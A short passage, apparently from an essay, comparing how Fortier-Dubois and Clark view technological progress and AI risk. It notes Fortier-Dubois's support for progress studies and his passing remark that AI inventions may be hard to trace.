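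Judging by his own words, he is therefore close to progress studies on vaccines, drugs and geoengineering, which he thinks people are too suspicious of. His words don't show which side he takes on AI risk. The closest he comes to taking one is remarking that people may find AI's inventions hard to trace. Clark finds a similar opacity frightening, but Fortier-Dubois mentions it in passing and doesn't say how he feels about it.
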